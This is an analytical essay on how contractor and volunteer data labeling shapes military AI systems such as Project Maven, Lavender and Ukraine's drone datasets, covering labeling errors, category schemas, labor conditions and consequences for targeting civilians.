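# Whose judgments are encoded when contractors label data for military AI

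## What a label is and how it reaches a military model

Military AI systems find vehicles in drone video, sort messages and people into categories, and draft text for analysts. Many of them learned to do this from examples people marked by hand. Each mark is called a label, and it can be a category like "truck", a box around an object, a transcript, or a choice between two answers. The person who makes it is a labeler, or annotator. Armed forces buy much of this work from data vendors, companies that sell labeled data or labeling services. Every label records somebody's judgment, and the model learns from that judgment along with the picture or text. Few records of defense labeling are public, so most measurements of labeling errors come from civilian material such as street photographs, tweets and heart scans. How far these measurements apply to military models varies.

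### How a model learns from labels

The usual method is supervised learning. The model receives an example, such as a video frame, and outputs a probability for every category on its list. A formula called the loss then measures how far this output is from the label. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (Chong, Hong and Manning, 2022) gives the loss for one example as −log p(y | x), where x is the example, y is the label, and p is the probability the model gave to that label. If the label is "armed" and the model gave it a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.6. At 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. Training software goes through all the examples many times, slightly changing the model's internal numbers in the direction that lowers the loss. The formula includes the frame and the label but not what the person in the frame was actually carrying, so a model that matches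 its labels perfectly has learned the labelers' answers, including their mistakes.

Engineers call the labels they treat as correct "ground truth", whether or not anyone has checked them against the world. These labels can miss many objects. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabeled four standard civilian image collections. In KITTI, a set of street scenes, the number of marked objects rose from 39,597 to 63,348, an increase of 60%. Some of the added objects were in regions that the original labelers had deliberately set aside as "don't care" and left unmarked. Most of the others were small, half hidden or crowded together. Among objects at least 40 pixels high that the new labelers had identified with high confidence, the number missing from the original labels equaled 2.4% of KITTI's original total. The problem is probably worse in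 drone video, because people and vehicles seen from altitude often cover only a few pixels. Missing labels harm ordinary training, because a model that finds an unmarked vehicle is penalized for a false alarm.

### Three kinds of model

A detector locates objects in images. To create its training data, labelers draw a box around each vehicle in a frame and choose a category for it. The best-known military example is the Pentagon's Project Maven, which was meant to turn the Defense Department's enormous stock of data into usable intelligence (Pellerin, 2017). Shabibi (2026) writes in *Maven's dawn* that several defense contractors helped train its models and that the models were first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia.

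A classifier assigns a whole item to a category. For intercepted messages, a labeler might read each text and mark it "threat" or "no threat". Classifiers can also sort people. According to Israeli intelligence sources whose accounts Fortune (2024) summarized, an army system named Lavender learned the characteristics of known Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad operatives and then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. The Israeli military disputes this, saying in a statement quoted by The Conversation that it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives and that Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. If the sources are right, the labels were earlier decisions that particular people were operatives, and the people who made those decisions may not have thought of them as labeling.

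A preference model scores a language model's answers. To train it, a labeler reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Training pushes the score of the chosen answer above that of the rejected one. Developers then use the scores to steer the language model, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. A labeler for a military model might compare two summaries of a patrol report, one short and confident, the other longer and full of caveats. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, point out that the method confines preferences to a single dimension. The score combines accuracy, brevity and caution in one number, and the labelers' choices determine how much each counts.

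### One frame, five judgments

Suppose a grainy frame from a drone camera shows a man walking beside a field, carrying a long object over his shoulder that could be a rifle or a hoe. People make judgments at five points before a model is trained on this frame.

Labeling starts with the buyer's list of categories, called the label schema, and labelers may choose only from it. If the schema offers only "armed" and "unarmed", they must mark the man as one or the other. Adding "cannot tell" would let them record their doubt, and if the only category were "person", they would not have to decide whether he is armed. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) describes a civilian parallel in which labelers must fit people in photographs into a preset list of races, with "Ambiguous" for the rest. In *The Achilles' Heel of AI* (2025), Cook and Klawa draw on work for the Defense Department and intelligence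 agencies. They write that such lists are hard to change once labeling has begun, and that a labeler who meets an ambiguous case is more likely to skip it than to ask for a revision.

Labeling instructions are the written rules for applying the schema. One buyer might write "when in doubt, mark armed", because a missed rifle could get soldiers killed. Another might require a visible barrel, because a farmer wrongly marked as armed could be killed. Labelers working for the two buyers would then give the same frame opposite labels, and both would be following their instructions. Penquitt and colleagues told their labelers to mark uncertain and partly visible objects too, which probably accounts for some of the objects they gained.

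The labeler decides cases that the rules don't settle. The same object may look like a hoe to someone who has worked on a farm and like a rifle to a former infantryman. A labeler at the end of a long shift may not look closely enough to tell.

Buyers often pay several people to label the same item, then use a rule to combine their answers into one label, a step called aggregation. If three of five labelers answer "armed", a majority vote stores "armed" and discards the other two answers. A soft label keeps the split, as 60% armed and 40% unarmed. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) notes that additional labels do not necessarily make the majority more reliable. For example, if the instructions favor "armed", adding more labelers will not remove that bias.

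Finally, someone checks the labels. A reviewer or committee may settle the disputed frame, which is called adjudication, or the vendor may compare labelers with one another. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* describes companies that monitor labelers for consistency and retrain them for specific tasks. Retraining makes their answers more alike, but whether they settle on the rifle or the hoe depends on the reviewer, who sees the same grainy frame they do.

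### Noise and systematic disagreement

Labelers may disagree about the man in the field because of slips, inattention or unclear images. This kind of disagreement is called noise. Systematic disagreement recurs because groups of labelers see or value things differently. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) makes a similar distinction between random errors, which shift labels in no consistent direction, and systematic errors, which repeatedly shift them in the same direction.

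*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a finer breakdown, in which a labeler's answer depends on how hard the item is, the labeler's stable tendencies, passing conditions such as fatigue, and what the labeler believes the right answer to be. The paper tests this model on 500 pairs of sentences. Four people labeled each pair, judging whether one sentence followed from the other. Differences between items accounted for more of the variation in errors than differences between labelers, though four labelers are too few to show how much people in general vary. Hard items also make the two kinds of disagreement harder to tell apart, since an unclear image can mislead everyone in the same direction, producing a shared error with no disagreement to reveal it.

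How far disagreement between labelers counts as error depends on the question. Kraus and Kroll place labeling tasks on a scale from observable facts, such as word counts, to judgments that draw on personal belief, such as whether a text is sexist. Image classification lies in between. Whether someone is "armed" has a right answer even when nobody can see it, but "threatening" is closer to a judgment of personal belief, and two careful labelers may never agree on it.

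Adding more data labeled the same way helps a model overcome random errors but reinforces consistent ones. Suppose a model is trained on frames of farm workers carrying tools, all of whom should be labeled "unarmed", and one label in five is wrong. If the errors are random, the mislabeled frames look no different from the rest, and the model can do no better than follow the majority. With five frames, there is about a 6% chance that most of the labels are wrong. With 51 frames, the chance is below one in 100,000. Now suppose that labelers mark "armed" whenever a tool rests on a shoulder, and that one worker in five carries it that way. The error rate is the same, but every wrong label goes with a visible feature. Five thousand more frames would add a thousand more examples of the same mistake, strengthening the model's tendency to classify a shouldered tool as a weapon.

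In *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), Reidsma and Carletta used simulation to test how labeling errors affect a neural network. They generated 3,000 artificial examples with known answers, corrupted the labels, and trained the network on 2,000 of them. They then scored it on the other 1,000, once against the corrupted labels and once against the true ones. When the errors were random, the network scored higher against the true labels. When the simulated labeler overused one category, the network learned to overuse it too, and where the overuse was strong, the usual test of scoring against the corrupted labels overstated the network's performance. This could happen even when kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, exceeded 0.8, which many researchers took as a guarantee of good data. A larger data set did not change the pattern.

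*Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (Peng and Jin, 2025) tested the effect of wrong labels on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. With half the labels wrong at random, a classifier still reached 85% accuracy. When each wrong label was always the next category on the list, accuracy fell to 41%. But with a third of the labels wrong, the two kinds of error did about equal damage, with accuracy at 89% and 88%. This is because Peng and Jin picked the images to mislabel at random within each category, so the correct label kept its majority until half were wrong. The damage depends on which label is most common among images that look alike. In the example of the shouldered tools, the wrong label is the most common one among such images at an overall error rate of only 20%.

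Human labelers' mistakes resemble the tools' mistakes more than they resemble random picks. In a task of marking parts of speech in tweets, Chong and colleagues replaced up to 20% of the labels with errors that real labelers had made. True performance fell steadily as the errors increased, while performance measured on similarly flawed test data appeared to rise. The same share of uniformly random errors did little harm. Models also appeared to perform well with up to a quarter of the labels wrong when Cook and Klawa put the same artificial errors into both training and validation data. Klawa's employer, Figure Eight Federal, sells labeling to defense customers and so has an interest in this finding, but the finding agrees with the academic work.

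Systematic labeling errors do more harm than random ones in some cases and less in others. Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training*, put false outlines into heart scans and found that consistent errors hurt more than random ones, but that an ordinary model still performed well with moderate amounts of either. For models that learn from ratings, *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that a systematic shift in the scores did almost no harm, while random errors did. Presumably, moving all ratings the same way keeps the answers in the same order, whereas a habit of favoring one sort of answer over another would change that order.

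### What labels do not decide

Labels are one of several influences on what a military model does. Another is the choice of footage, which comes before labeling. Maven began with footage from Somalia, and Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that the company Enabled Intelligence is to train drone software on video from Ukraine. Such video shows the vehicles, clothing and terrain of one war, so a model trained on it may do worse in another, however carefully people label the video. Many models are also pretrained, which means they first learn from large general collections of data. Chong and colleagues cite evidence that pretraining makes models more resistant to label errors, although the model in their own tweet experiment was pretrained and the human errors still affected it. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, labeling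 at Maven ran in repeated cycles with work on algorithms and feedback from users, which could also alter the result.

A score becomes a decision only when somebody sets a cut-off. One source quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre said that the number of targets in Gaza depended on "where you set the bar" for a Hamas operative, and that under a broader definition the machine began to return police and civil defence staff. Fortune reports that the training data had included some civil defence workers. Either the broader definition or the training data could put the same names on a list, and an outsider who saw only the list could not tell which was responsible. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says such a model can be expected to carry the biases of the people who built and trained it, but it also relays a report that the military tolerated a misidentification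 rate of about 10%. Commanders chose that tolerance, and they also chose how thoroughly people reviewed the targets. In the reporting that Longreads (2024) excerpts, one source spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was male.

A strike can go wrong even when the label is correct. Shabibi reports that in 2019, near the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human viewers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men. A survivor said the three of them were farm laborers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. The software was right that there was a vehicle on the road. Flawless labeling would have produced the same detection, because the category "vehicle" includes no information about who is inside.

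## Who labels defense data, and what they are told

At least three kinds of workers label data for armed forces. Anonymous crowds do small tasks online for small sums, American staff with security clearances work in an office in Virginia, and volunteers and company teams in Ukraine mark combat footage for the defense ministry. Most of the evidence about them comes from contract notices, job advertisements, leaked emails and interviews. It covers hiring and pay fairly well but rarely shows how anyone labeled a particular frame.

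### Anonymous crowds

In October 2017 Google, then a contractor on Project Maven, sent raw images to CrowdFlower, a company that split large jobs into tiny tasks and offered them to people who signed up on its website. Emails obtained by The Intercept show that labeling instructions went with the images, and that engineers improved the instructions over the following month. CrowdFlower, later renamed Figure Eight, had many users in Venezuela, Indonesia, Russia and the United States.

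Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed in 2018 that the company had worked on Maven. He said the labelers had not known they were working for Google or the military, and that most customers chose to stay anonymous. A former worker said people on the platform usually got some reason for a task, such as helping machines recognize a product, but not the name of the company receiving the data. Someone drawing boxes around buildings for Figure Eight had no way of knowing that the Pentagon wanted its officials to be able to click on a building and see the people and vehicles associated with it. Such crowd sites paid as little as $1 an hour, though the rate for the Maven images is not public.

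Appen, an Australian company with about a million workers worldwide, supplied the US military for much longer. *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (Pulitzer Center, 2026) reports contracts worth $17 million between 2005 and 2020, all for language projects. One, worth $145,000, was connected with the Rivet Joint, a spy plane that can intercept communications from 150 miles away. Two others mention Somali. Under one, Appen sold a database of transcribed Somali telephone conversations, which developers use to build speech recognition. The other was for an Air Force research project on "speech and audio exploitation technologies" for military use.

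International sanctions made it hard to pay people inside Somalia, so Appen looked for Somali speakers in Kenya. A man the reporters call Ismail had left Somalia as a child and was living in Kakuma, a refugee camp in the Kenyan desert. At various times between 2015 and 2018 he transcribed short recordings for Appen, some of them from news reports or public meetings, and typed out every interruption and background noise. If he got something wrong, the recording came back to him. He remembers the pay as good for the time. The platform didn't show even the project manager's name, and he and his friends used to ask one another what the recordings were for.

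Their managers knew little more. Nine former Appen managers told the reporters that the company closely guarded the details of its military projects. One of them, called Will in the article, ran teams of Somali workers and helped standardize the spelling of Somali, which has several dialects. The only dictionary his team could find was from Italian to Somali. In effect, Appen's staff were deciding what correct Somali would be for any software trained on the data. Will knew that some of his projects were for military agencies and thought most of them were peaceful. On one project he felt he was part of a war somewhere, but he could not get an answer about it.

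No published evidence links a specific worker's task to a military contract. Ismail transcribed Somali, and Appen sold Somali transcripts to the military, but his work may have gone to a technology company, the military or both. The evidence on Maven is stronger because Figure Eight confirmed that its crowd workers labeled the images, but The Intercept doesn't identify any individual who worked on them.

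In *Done Data Work?*, Krystal Kauffman (2026), an American with a geology degree, describes labeling images for a client named GeoHIVE on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdwork site. For a few years she searched satellite and aerial images for cranes, whales and tortoises. Then the client asked her to mark "border crossings" in a desert, giving footpaths and single tire tracks as examples. Each set of 10 to 15 images paid between 25 and 65 cents. Nobody told her where the desert was or why the client wanted the paths marked, and she quit after a few sets because she suspected that someone would use her marks to catch people. GeoHIVE belonged to Maxar Intelligence, which had contracts with the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security, but she does not know whether her task served either department.

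Reporters have traced labeling tasks in Russia to particular clients, although the work was for domestic surveillance, not the army. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Paid pennies to train tools of repression* (2024) documents how workers in India, Turkey, Pakistan and Bangladesh did tasks on the gig platform Toloka for NTechLab and Tevian, two companies that supply software to Moscow's camera network. The tasks included drawing boxes around human bodies and identifying what people in short clips were doing. The European Union sanctioned both companies in July 2023 for contributing to the detention of protesters. Toloka told the Bureau that only its Russian subsidiary had a contract with the two companies, and that the amount of work during a later move to a separate Russian platform was immaterial.

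Toloka's workers could often see which company had requested a task, but they could infer little about its purpose from the name, since few people in India would have known what NTechLab sold or to whom. A worker whom the Bureau calls Santosh did not know of the possible link to political surveillance until the reporters told him.

There is less evidence about African workers. In The Continent's *Toloka gig workers train AIs* (2024), five current and former Toloka freelancers said they had not known what their work was used for. One, from South Africa, had earned about $7 in two months. GIJN's later *Tips to Investigate AI Labor Abuses in the Global South* states that East Africans helped train the Russian systems. But the Bureau's original article names no African country, and the five freelancers may have worked for Toloka's other clients, which included search engines and self-driving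 car makers.

### Cleared staff in Virginia

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, took over Maven in 2022. For some years Maven's labels came from Scale AI, a San Francisco company. NGA's *Contract Announcements* list a one-year, $24 million deal from July 2024 for Scale to label Maven data. According to the same list, on September 25, 2025, NGA awarded a contract called Sequoia, with a ceiling of $708.3 million, to Enabled Intelligence, a five-year-old company in Falls Church, Virginia. The contract runs for three years, with an option for four more, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract*.

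NGA (2024) called Sequoia its largest labeling effort to date when it invited bids. The labels are meant to help Maven's software find, track and classify objects, and some will go to language models. The agency posted the full request for proposals on a classified website, so any requirements it set there for the labelers, the categories or the checking of labels are not public.

In its public job advertisement *Geospatial AI Data Annotator*, Enabled Intelligence asks for US citizenship and eligibility for a Top Secret/SCI clearance, which gives access to some of the government's most sensitive intelligence. Labelers must work in the Falls Church office from Monday to Friday, follow labeling guidelines and pay close attention during repetitive tasks. In 2024 the company also advertised for people who already held the clearance. That advertisement, *TS-SCI Cleared Data Annotator*, lists a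 high school degree only as desirable. The company does not ask for military experience, a foreign language or knowledge of any region in either advertisement, although it says that its staff include veterans and subject experts.

Enabled Intelligence recruits heavily among neurodivergent people, including people with autism. Its chief executive, Peter Kant, told the Observer's *This A.I. Startup Hiring Neurodivergent Workers Beats Scale AI* that neurodivergent people made up 60% of its more than 130 employees. Some came through a week-long boot camp and paid internship run with Melwood, a nonprofit for people with disabilities. According to ClearanceJobs' *Enabled Intelligence Plans to Hire and Train 100 Neurodiverse AI Data Analysts* (2024), boot camp graduates can then get a security clearance.

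The company doubled its workforce in the last week of October 2025 and doubled it again by early November, so about three in four employees had then been there for a few weeks at most. A year later it had 150 employees in Virginia, according to Newsroom America's *Enabled Intelligence Expands Falls Church HQ to 30,000 Square Feet* (2026). New labelers rely more than experienced ones on written instructions and on whoever corrects their work, so a small group of trainers and reviewers may have strongly influenced the early Sequoia labels.

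Bloomberg visited when the company had only 25 employees. Pay started at $20 an hour, with health insurance and paid leave. Jordan Wright, a 25-year-old labeler, outlined hundreds of shapes a day in satellite images, including Tu-160 bombers parked at a Russian base. He grew up infatuated with military aircraft, and he knew that his outlines would train software to find them for a US intelligence agency. Ismail and the Figure Eight crowd knew far less. Cleared staff probably don't learn which operations use their labels, though, because classified programs normally tell people only what their own task requires.

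The company puts its labeling accuracy at about 95%, but it has not said in its announcements who made the reference labels used to measure accuracy or how hard the test images were. The reference labels are probably right for bombers on a runway. If the images showed people doing something ambiguous, 95% could mean only that labelers had learned to agree with their reviewers. An intelligence official told Bloomberg that, according to research, autistic intelligence officers are less prone to cognitive bias. If so, they may well label aircraft more reliably, but this would not settle what should count as hostile behavior.

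It is hard to tell how much of Sequoia these 150 people will label. Spread evenly over seven years, the ceiling comes to about $100 million a year, or some $675,000 per employee. The government may never order that much, and part of the money will go to partners, including Whiteboard Federal, the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, and Vantor, formerly Maxar Intelligence, which owns the GeoHIVE tasks that Kauffman gave up. There is no sign that crowd workers label anything for Sequoia, and Kant told Bloomberg that cheaper foreign labor was not an option for agencies with sensitive or classified data. The Observer reports that Enabled Intelligence does all its labeling in-house.

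In August 2026, Enabled Intelligence took on Seekr as a subcontractor to build AI agents that speed up labeling and quality checks, according to Intelligence Community News' *Enabled Intelligence partners with Seekr on NGA, other IC contracts*. If the agents draft labels for people to accept or correct, staff will apply their judgment later in the process, and perhaps less often.

Enabled Intelligence also sells pre-labeled data. In 2026 it added a collection from Ukraine, based on more than half a million hours of drone footage, with labels for aerial objects, types of vehicle and "ground activity". Kant told DefenseScoop (*Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’*) that approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries could have it immediately, but he did not disclose where the footage came from. It is also unclear who labeled it. If all 150 employees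 spent 2,000 hours a year watching the footage, they would need 20 months to see it once. Presumably the labels cover only selected stretches, software drafted many of them, or people outside the company helped. A buyer would want to know which, especially because "ground activity" is so open to interpretation.

### Ukraine's volunteers, companies and soldiers

Ukraine's own data collection began with volunteers. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the fullest account of who labeled the data. At the start of the Russian invasion in 2022, a volunteer team collected and labeled video from cameras along major roads so that software could recognize and locate Russian vehicles. The team later became Avengers, a unit within Delta, the defense ministry's project for a digital battlefield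 map. After the Russians retreated from the north, few of their vehicles used those roads, so Avengers switched to drone footage, which was much more plentiful and showed objects at many sizes and angles.

The ministry did not have enough people to label all this, so volunteers and teams from private companies helped. Avengers wrote formal standards, covering things such as image resolution and season, to keep the labels consistent. CSIS does not report how many people took part, how many had served in the military, or what they earned. It is also unclear who settled disagreements between volunteers and company labelers over what an image showed.

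Soldiers may also have labeled some of the data. Most of the footage comes from Delta, according to *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. In Delta's live video service, several operators can watch one drone's stream and jointly record tank positions, destroyed vehicles and artillery strikes. Each entry pairs video with a person's judgment about it, so it could serve as a label. Some of these entries were probably included in the training data, but neither the ministry nor CSIS says so.

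Job advertisements give some idea of what people who label defense data do. In Ukrainian Ground Forces' *UAV Intelligence Materials Decoder*, a Ukrainian army brigade seeks a soldier to find and classify objects in drone photographs and video, working in the combat area but away from the front line. The brigade offers 50,000 to 120,000 hryvnias, presumably a month, and asks for attentiveness and the ability to spend long periods at a screen. This is intelligence work, and the brigade does not mention AI training. In Djinni's *Computer Vision Data Annotator*, a defense startup seeks a civilian specifically to prepare drone video for AI training. The startup claims access to the world's largest privately owned collection of such video and stresses that the job is not bulk labeling.

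The Ukrainian defense ministry's collection now has 5 million labeled frames of tanks, artillery, air defense systems, infantry and drones. In March 2026 the defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that allies could use Ukraine's battlefield data to train drone software, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). Partners can use selected data on a platform named Avengers Labs, while the full database stays under Ukrainian control. Companies that apply must have no owners or managers with ties to Russia, but the ministry has announced no comparable rule about who may label the data.

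In August the United Kingdom signed an agreement for access to Ukraine's Avengers Labs data. A defense source confirmed that Britain might use the data for "decision support and target identification functions" (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*). A British targeting system could then depend on distinctions that Ukrainian volunteers drew under standards the British did not help write.

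Ukraine has a second platform, the Brave1 Dataroom, built with the American company Palantir. It focuses on airborne targets such as Shahed attack drones, and Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports on its use in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. Who labels the data probably matters less there, because although a Shahed in flight is hard to see, labelers have little room to disagree about what it is and would not mistake a civilian for one.

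### How hiring shapes the range of views

No public study has compared how crowdworkers, Americans with security clearances and Ukrainian volunteers label the same military images. Any claim about how a hiring rule affects the labels is therefore an inference from who can get the job.

The work attracts people for whom a few cents a task is worth having. Many live in poorer countries, and some, like Kauffman when she started, are too ill to work outside the home. They vary widely in nationality but much less in income. Their mix of nationalities may help, since a labeler from an Indonesian village might recognize a hoe that an office worker in Virginia would mistake for a rifle. But Figure Eight did not need to choose people who knew the place in the picture, so any local knowledge they brought was luck. Labelers also have a reason to hurry, because they are paid by the task.

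To have speech labeled, the buyer has to choose people with some connection to the place. Only a Somali speaker can transcribe Somali, and in Kenya many Somali speakers are refugees from the civil war or the children of refugees. They understand dialects and allusions that an American would miss. Because they or their parents left, they may also see the armed groups and the government differently from people who stayed. This would have very little effect on a plain transcript, but it could matter a great deal if the same people had to mark conversations as threatening. The known Somali contracts do not mention such labels.

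Citizenship and clearance rules exclude almost everyone who lives where the United States flies its drones. Investigators also look into an applicant's foreign relatives and contacts, which probably makes it harder for Americans with family in Somalia or Syria to qualify. There are good reasons for these rules, since the images are secret and a hostile labeler could sabotage a model. The exclusions do little harm when the task is labeling Russian bombers, where an aviation enthusiast like Wright is likely to do better than a random crowd worker. They do more harm when the images show daily life. If nobody in the office knows how people in a Syrian village carry their tools, several labelers may make the same mistake. Hiring neurodivergent people brings in a group that many employers overlook, but it does not supply that knowledge.

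The Ukrainian volunteers and soldiers who label data have chosen a side or been called up to fight for it, and they know the enemy's equipment from recent experience. Russian vehicles often carry added cages and improvised armor, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis. Software trained on older images may fail to recognize a tank with these changes, so labelers who have seen the latest modifications have an advantage. They also have strong reasons to fear missing a tank or a squad of infantry, and may mark a doubtful shape as hostile where a labeler far from the war would leave it unmarked. If they do, an army that uses the data in another conflict, with more civilians near the targets, would inherit the same tendency.

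Telling labelers what the work is for also changes who does it. Google's employees knew about Maven, and several resigned in protest while others openly challenged the company's leaders. When Pleskow was asked in 2018 about the labelers at Figure Eight, he was unaware of any discontent among them, even after the press had revealed the project. Most may never have found out that they had taken part. Secrecy keeps people who might object in the workforce, because they don't know there is anything to object to. It also gives them no reason to take special care over a box that may end up around a person's house. The experiments on hidden purposes discussed later test whether knowing the purpose changes the labels.

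Kauffman wants platforms to let workers opt out of projects that involve weapons or surveillance. This would be easy, because the sites already sort workers by details as minor as whether they own an iPhone. It would be fairer to workers like her, but it would also leave the labeling of desert footpaths to people less troubled by the task, who might be more willing than she was to label a tire track as a border crossing.

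## How categories and written instructions decide labels in advance

Every buyer settles some questions in advance through the label schema and the labeling instructions. Kauffman's client, for example, had decided that a footpath could be a "border crossing" before she opened her first desert image. She could mark the paths or quit. How many questions a buyer settles depends on whether it wants labelers to apply a rule or give an opinion.

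### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two aims that instructions can have. Under prescriptive instructions, labelers apply one view that the buyer has written down, whether or not they agree with it. Under descriptive instructions, they report their own view, and the labels work like survey answers. A social media company that wants software to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher who wants to know what different people find hateful needs descriptive ones. Many dataset makers never choose between the two, so their labels neither follow one rule nor measure opinion.

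To illustrate the difference, the researchers randomly split 60 people into three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The group asked "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" agreed 74% of the time on average, for a kappa of 0.20. In the group given detailed guidelines, agreement rose to 94% and kappa to 0.78. The third group got only a short definition of hate speech, and its kappa was 0.15. If a military buyer defined "threat" in a single sentence, labelers would probably keep using their own ideas of a threat while the buyer assumed they shared a rule. The kappa of 0.78 shows that people followed the detailed guidelines, but it doesn't show that the guidelines were right.

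Prescriptive instructions suit vehicle classes such as tanks. The buyer can describe a tank's tracks, turret and gun, and doesn't need labelers' personal opinions about what a tank is. If two labelers still disagree, either one of them has made a mistake or the description is incomplete, and the buyer can correct either problem.

"Hostile intent" is much harder to write a rule for because intent can't be seen. The buyer has to substitute a visible behavior, such as "walks toward the checkpoint and does not stop". Labelers could apply that rule consistently, but the model would learn to find anyone who keeps walking toward a checkpoint, including people who did not hear the order to halt. Descriptive labels suit this category better because they at least record disagreement between labelers. If only 11 of 20 labelers see a threat in a clip, the buyer learns that the clip is ambiguous.

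The buyer must decide whose opinions to collect, because infantrymen may well see more threats than people who live near a checkpoint. Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing a population's views takes dozens or even hundreds of labelers per item, which few buyers could afford for a million frames. An army also needs one rule for when its soldiers may shoot, so it will be tempted to base the labels on that rule.

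### What each xView rule decides

One defense-sponsored dataset has an unusually detailed public record of its labeling. *xView* (Lam, Kuzma and colleagues, 2018) describes a collection of satellite images covering more than 1,400 square kilometers, with about a million labeled objects. Several of the researchers worked for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) or for the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, a Pentagon office. They trained labelers online and in person, and had them work at a single facility under detailed guidelines.

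The makers started with a wide range of categories and cut it to 60, most of them grouped under seven parent categories such as "truck" and "building". The list includes a yacht and a cement mixer but no tank, warship or fighter jet. This is reasonable for a collection also intended for census mapping and disaster response. Still, a labeler who came across a tank had no correct label to choose, and a model trained only on these labels could not identify one as a tank.

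Grouping objects into categories also involves choices. Pickups are grouped with cargo trucks under "truck", while small cars and buses are "passenger vehicles". In many places a pickup is the family car, and an analyst who used the model to count trucks near a depot would include it. "Hut/tent" is a single category, so a farmer's hut, a refugee's tent and a soldier's tent all get the same label.

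A labeler who could not confidently tell a pickup from a utility truck was supposed to use the parent category, "truck". This handles doubt better than forcing a choice, but anyone who later reads the label "truck" cannot tell whether the labeler was unsure or saw a type of truck missing from the list. Helicopters, helipads and storage tanks have no parent category, so a labeler who half suspected that a round roof was a storage tank had to mark it as one or leave it out.

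Labelers had to mark every object that was at least about 20% visible. This threshold spares them from guessing what an object is from a small piece of roof or wheel. But a truck with only its hood showing from under the trees goes unmarked, and training then penalizes the model for finding it. In a war, hidden vehicles are often the ones an army most wants to find, so a military buyer might set the threshold lower and accept more wrong guesses.

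The published description leaves out some of the rules. Labelers could message the makers directly, and one of their questions was how a facility differs from a building. The paper includes the question but not the answer, which must have determined many labels.

To check quality, the makers and some professional imagery analysts labeled six square kilometers from each of what appear to have been four batches, under 2% of the total area. A batch passed if at least 75% of the workers' boxes matched an expert's box and the workers had found at least 95% of the experts' objects. This standard tolerated more false alarms than misses, since up to a quarter of the boxes could be wrong by the experts' judgment but only one in 20 of the experts' objects could be missing. That does little harm when counting bulldozers, but a buyer of targeting software who copied the pass mark would also be favoring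 false alarms over misses, in a setting where a false alarm could kill someone.

A category may also be too fine for the images. The makers trained a standard detector on the data, and it scored below 1% on both "pickup truck" and "hut/tent", though each had over a thousand examples. On "small car" it scored between 36% and 41%. At 30 centimeters per pixel, an image may not show enough detail to distinguish a pickup from other vehicles, even if a labeler has confidently named it.

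### "Hamas operative" as a training label

Definitions matter more when the category is a kind of person. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, gives the fullest account of the Israeli system, drawing on the accounts of six intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets in Gaza. A source who had worked with the military data science team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defense workers in the training data, along with employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. He worried most about the effect on other civilians, because Lavender learned from these people's communication patterns and so became more likely to pick out civilians who communicated in similar ways.

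Human Rights Watch describes a training method that would make such a definition especially influential. In a February 2023 presentation, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool for finding "new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or based on the same technology. Analysts label some people as members of armed groups but label no one as a civilian, and the software scores everyone else by their resemblance to the people labeled. If those people include an ambulance dispatcher, the dispatcher's calls help define what a militant's calls look like, and there are no examples labeled "civilian" to offset that.

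Elliott, in *Expedient or Reckless?*, imagines a simpler system in which people write down the attributes of a Hamas member and the software finds matches. A careless definition might cover any man of fighting age with a connection to somebody in Hamas's political, military or administrative apparatus. Elliott thinks killing someone because of such a match alone would be criminal. Whether the military wrote down attributes or supplied examples, it first had to decide who counted. One of Abraham's sources asked whether the term covers a man who helps Hamas without drawing a salary, or one who has left the organization. Anyone who compiles a list of known operatives decides these questions, even if nobody on the team discusses them.

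Abraham reports that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found Lavender 90% accurate, and the army then approved its sweeping use. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), which draws on the same six officers, also gives the 90% figure. But it is unclear what the checkers counted as correct, because Abraham describes the figure in one place as accuracy about affiliation with Hamas and in another as accuracy about membership in its military wing. A police officer in Gaza could be affiliated with the Hamas government without belonging to the military wing. If the checkers used the loose definition, they would have counted him as correctly identified and repeated the definition's error.

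Lavender marked up to 37,000 people, so even at face value, an error rate of 10 percent implies up to 3,700 mistakes. The rate may have been higher at times. A senior officer said the army attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets, and the check covered only the threshold in use when the staff drew the sample.

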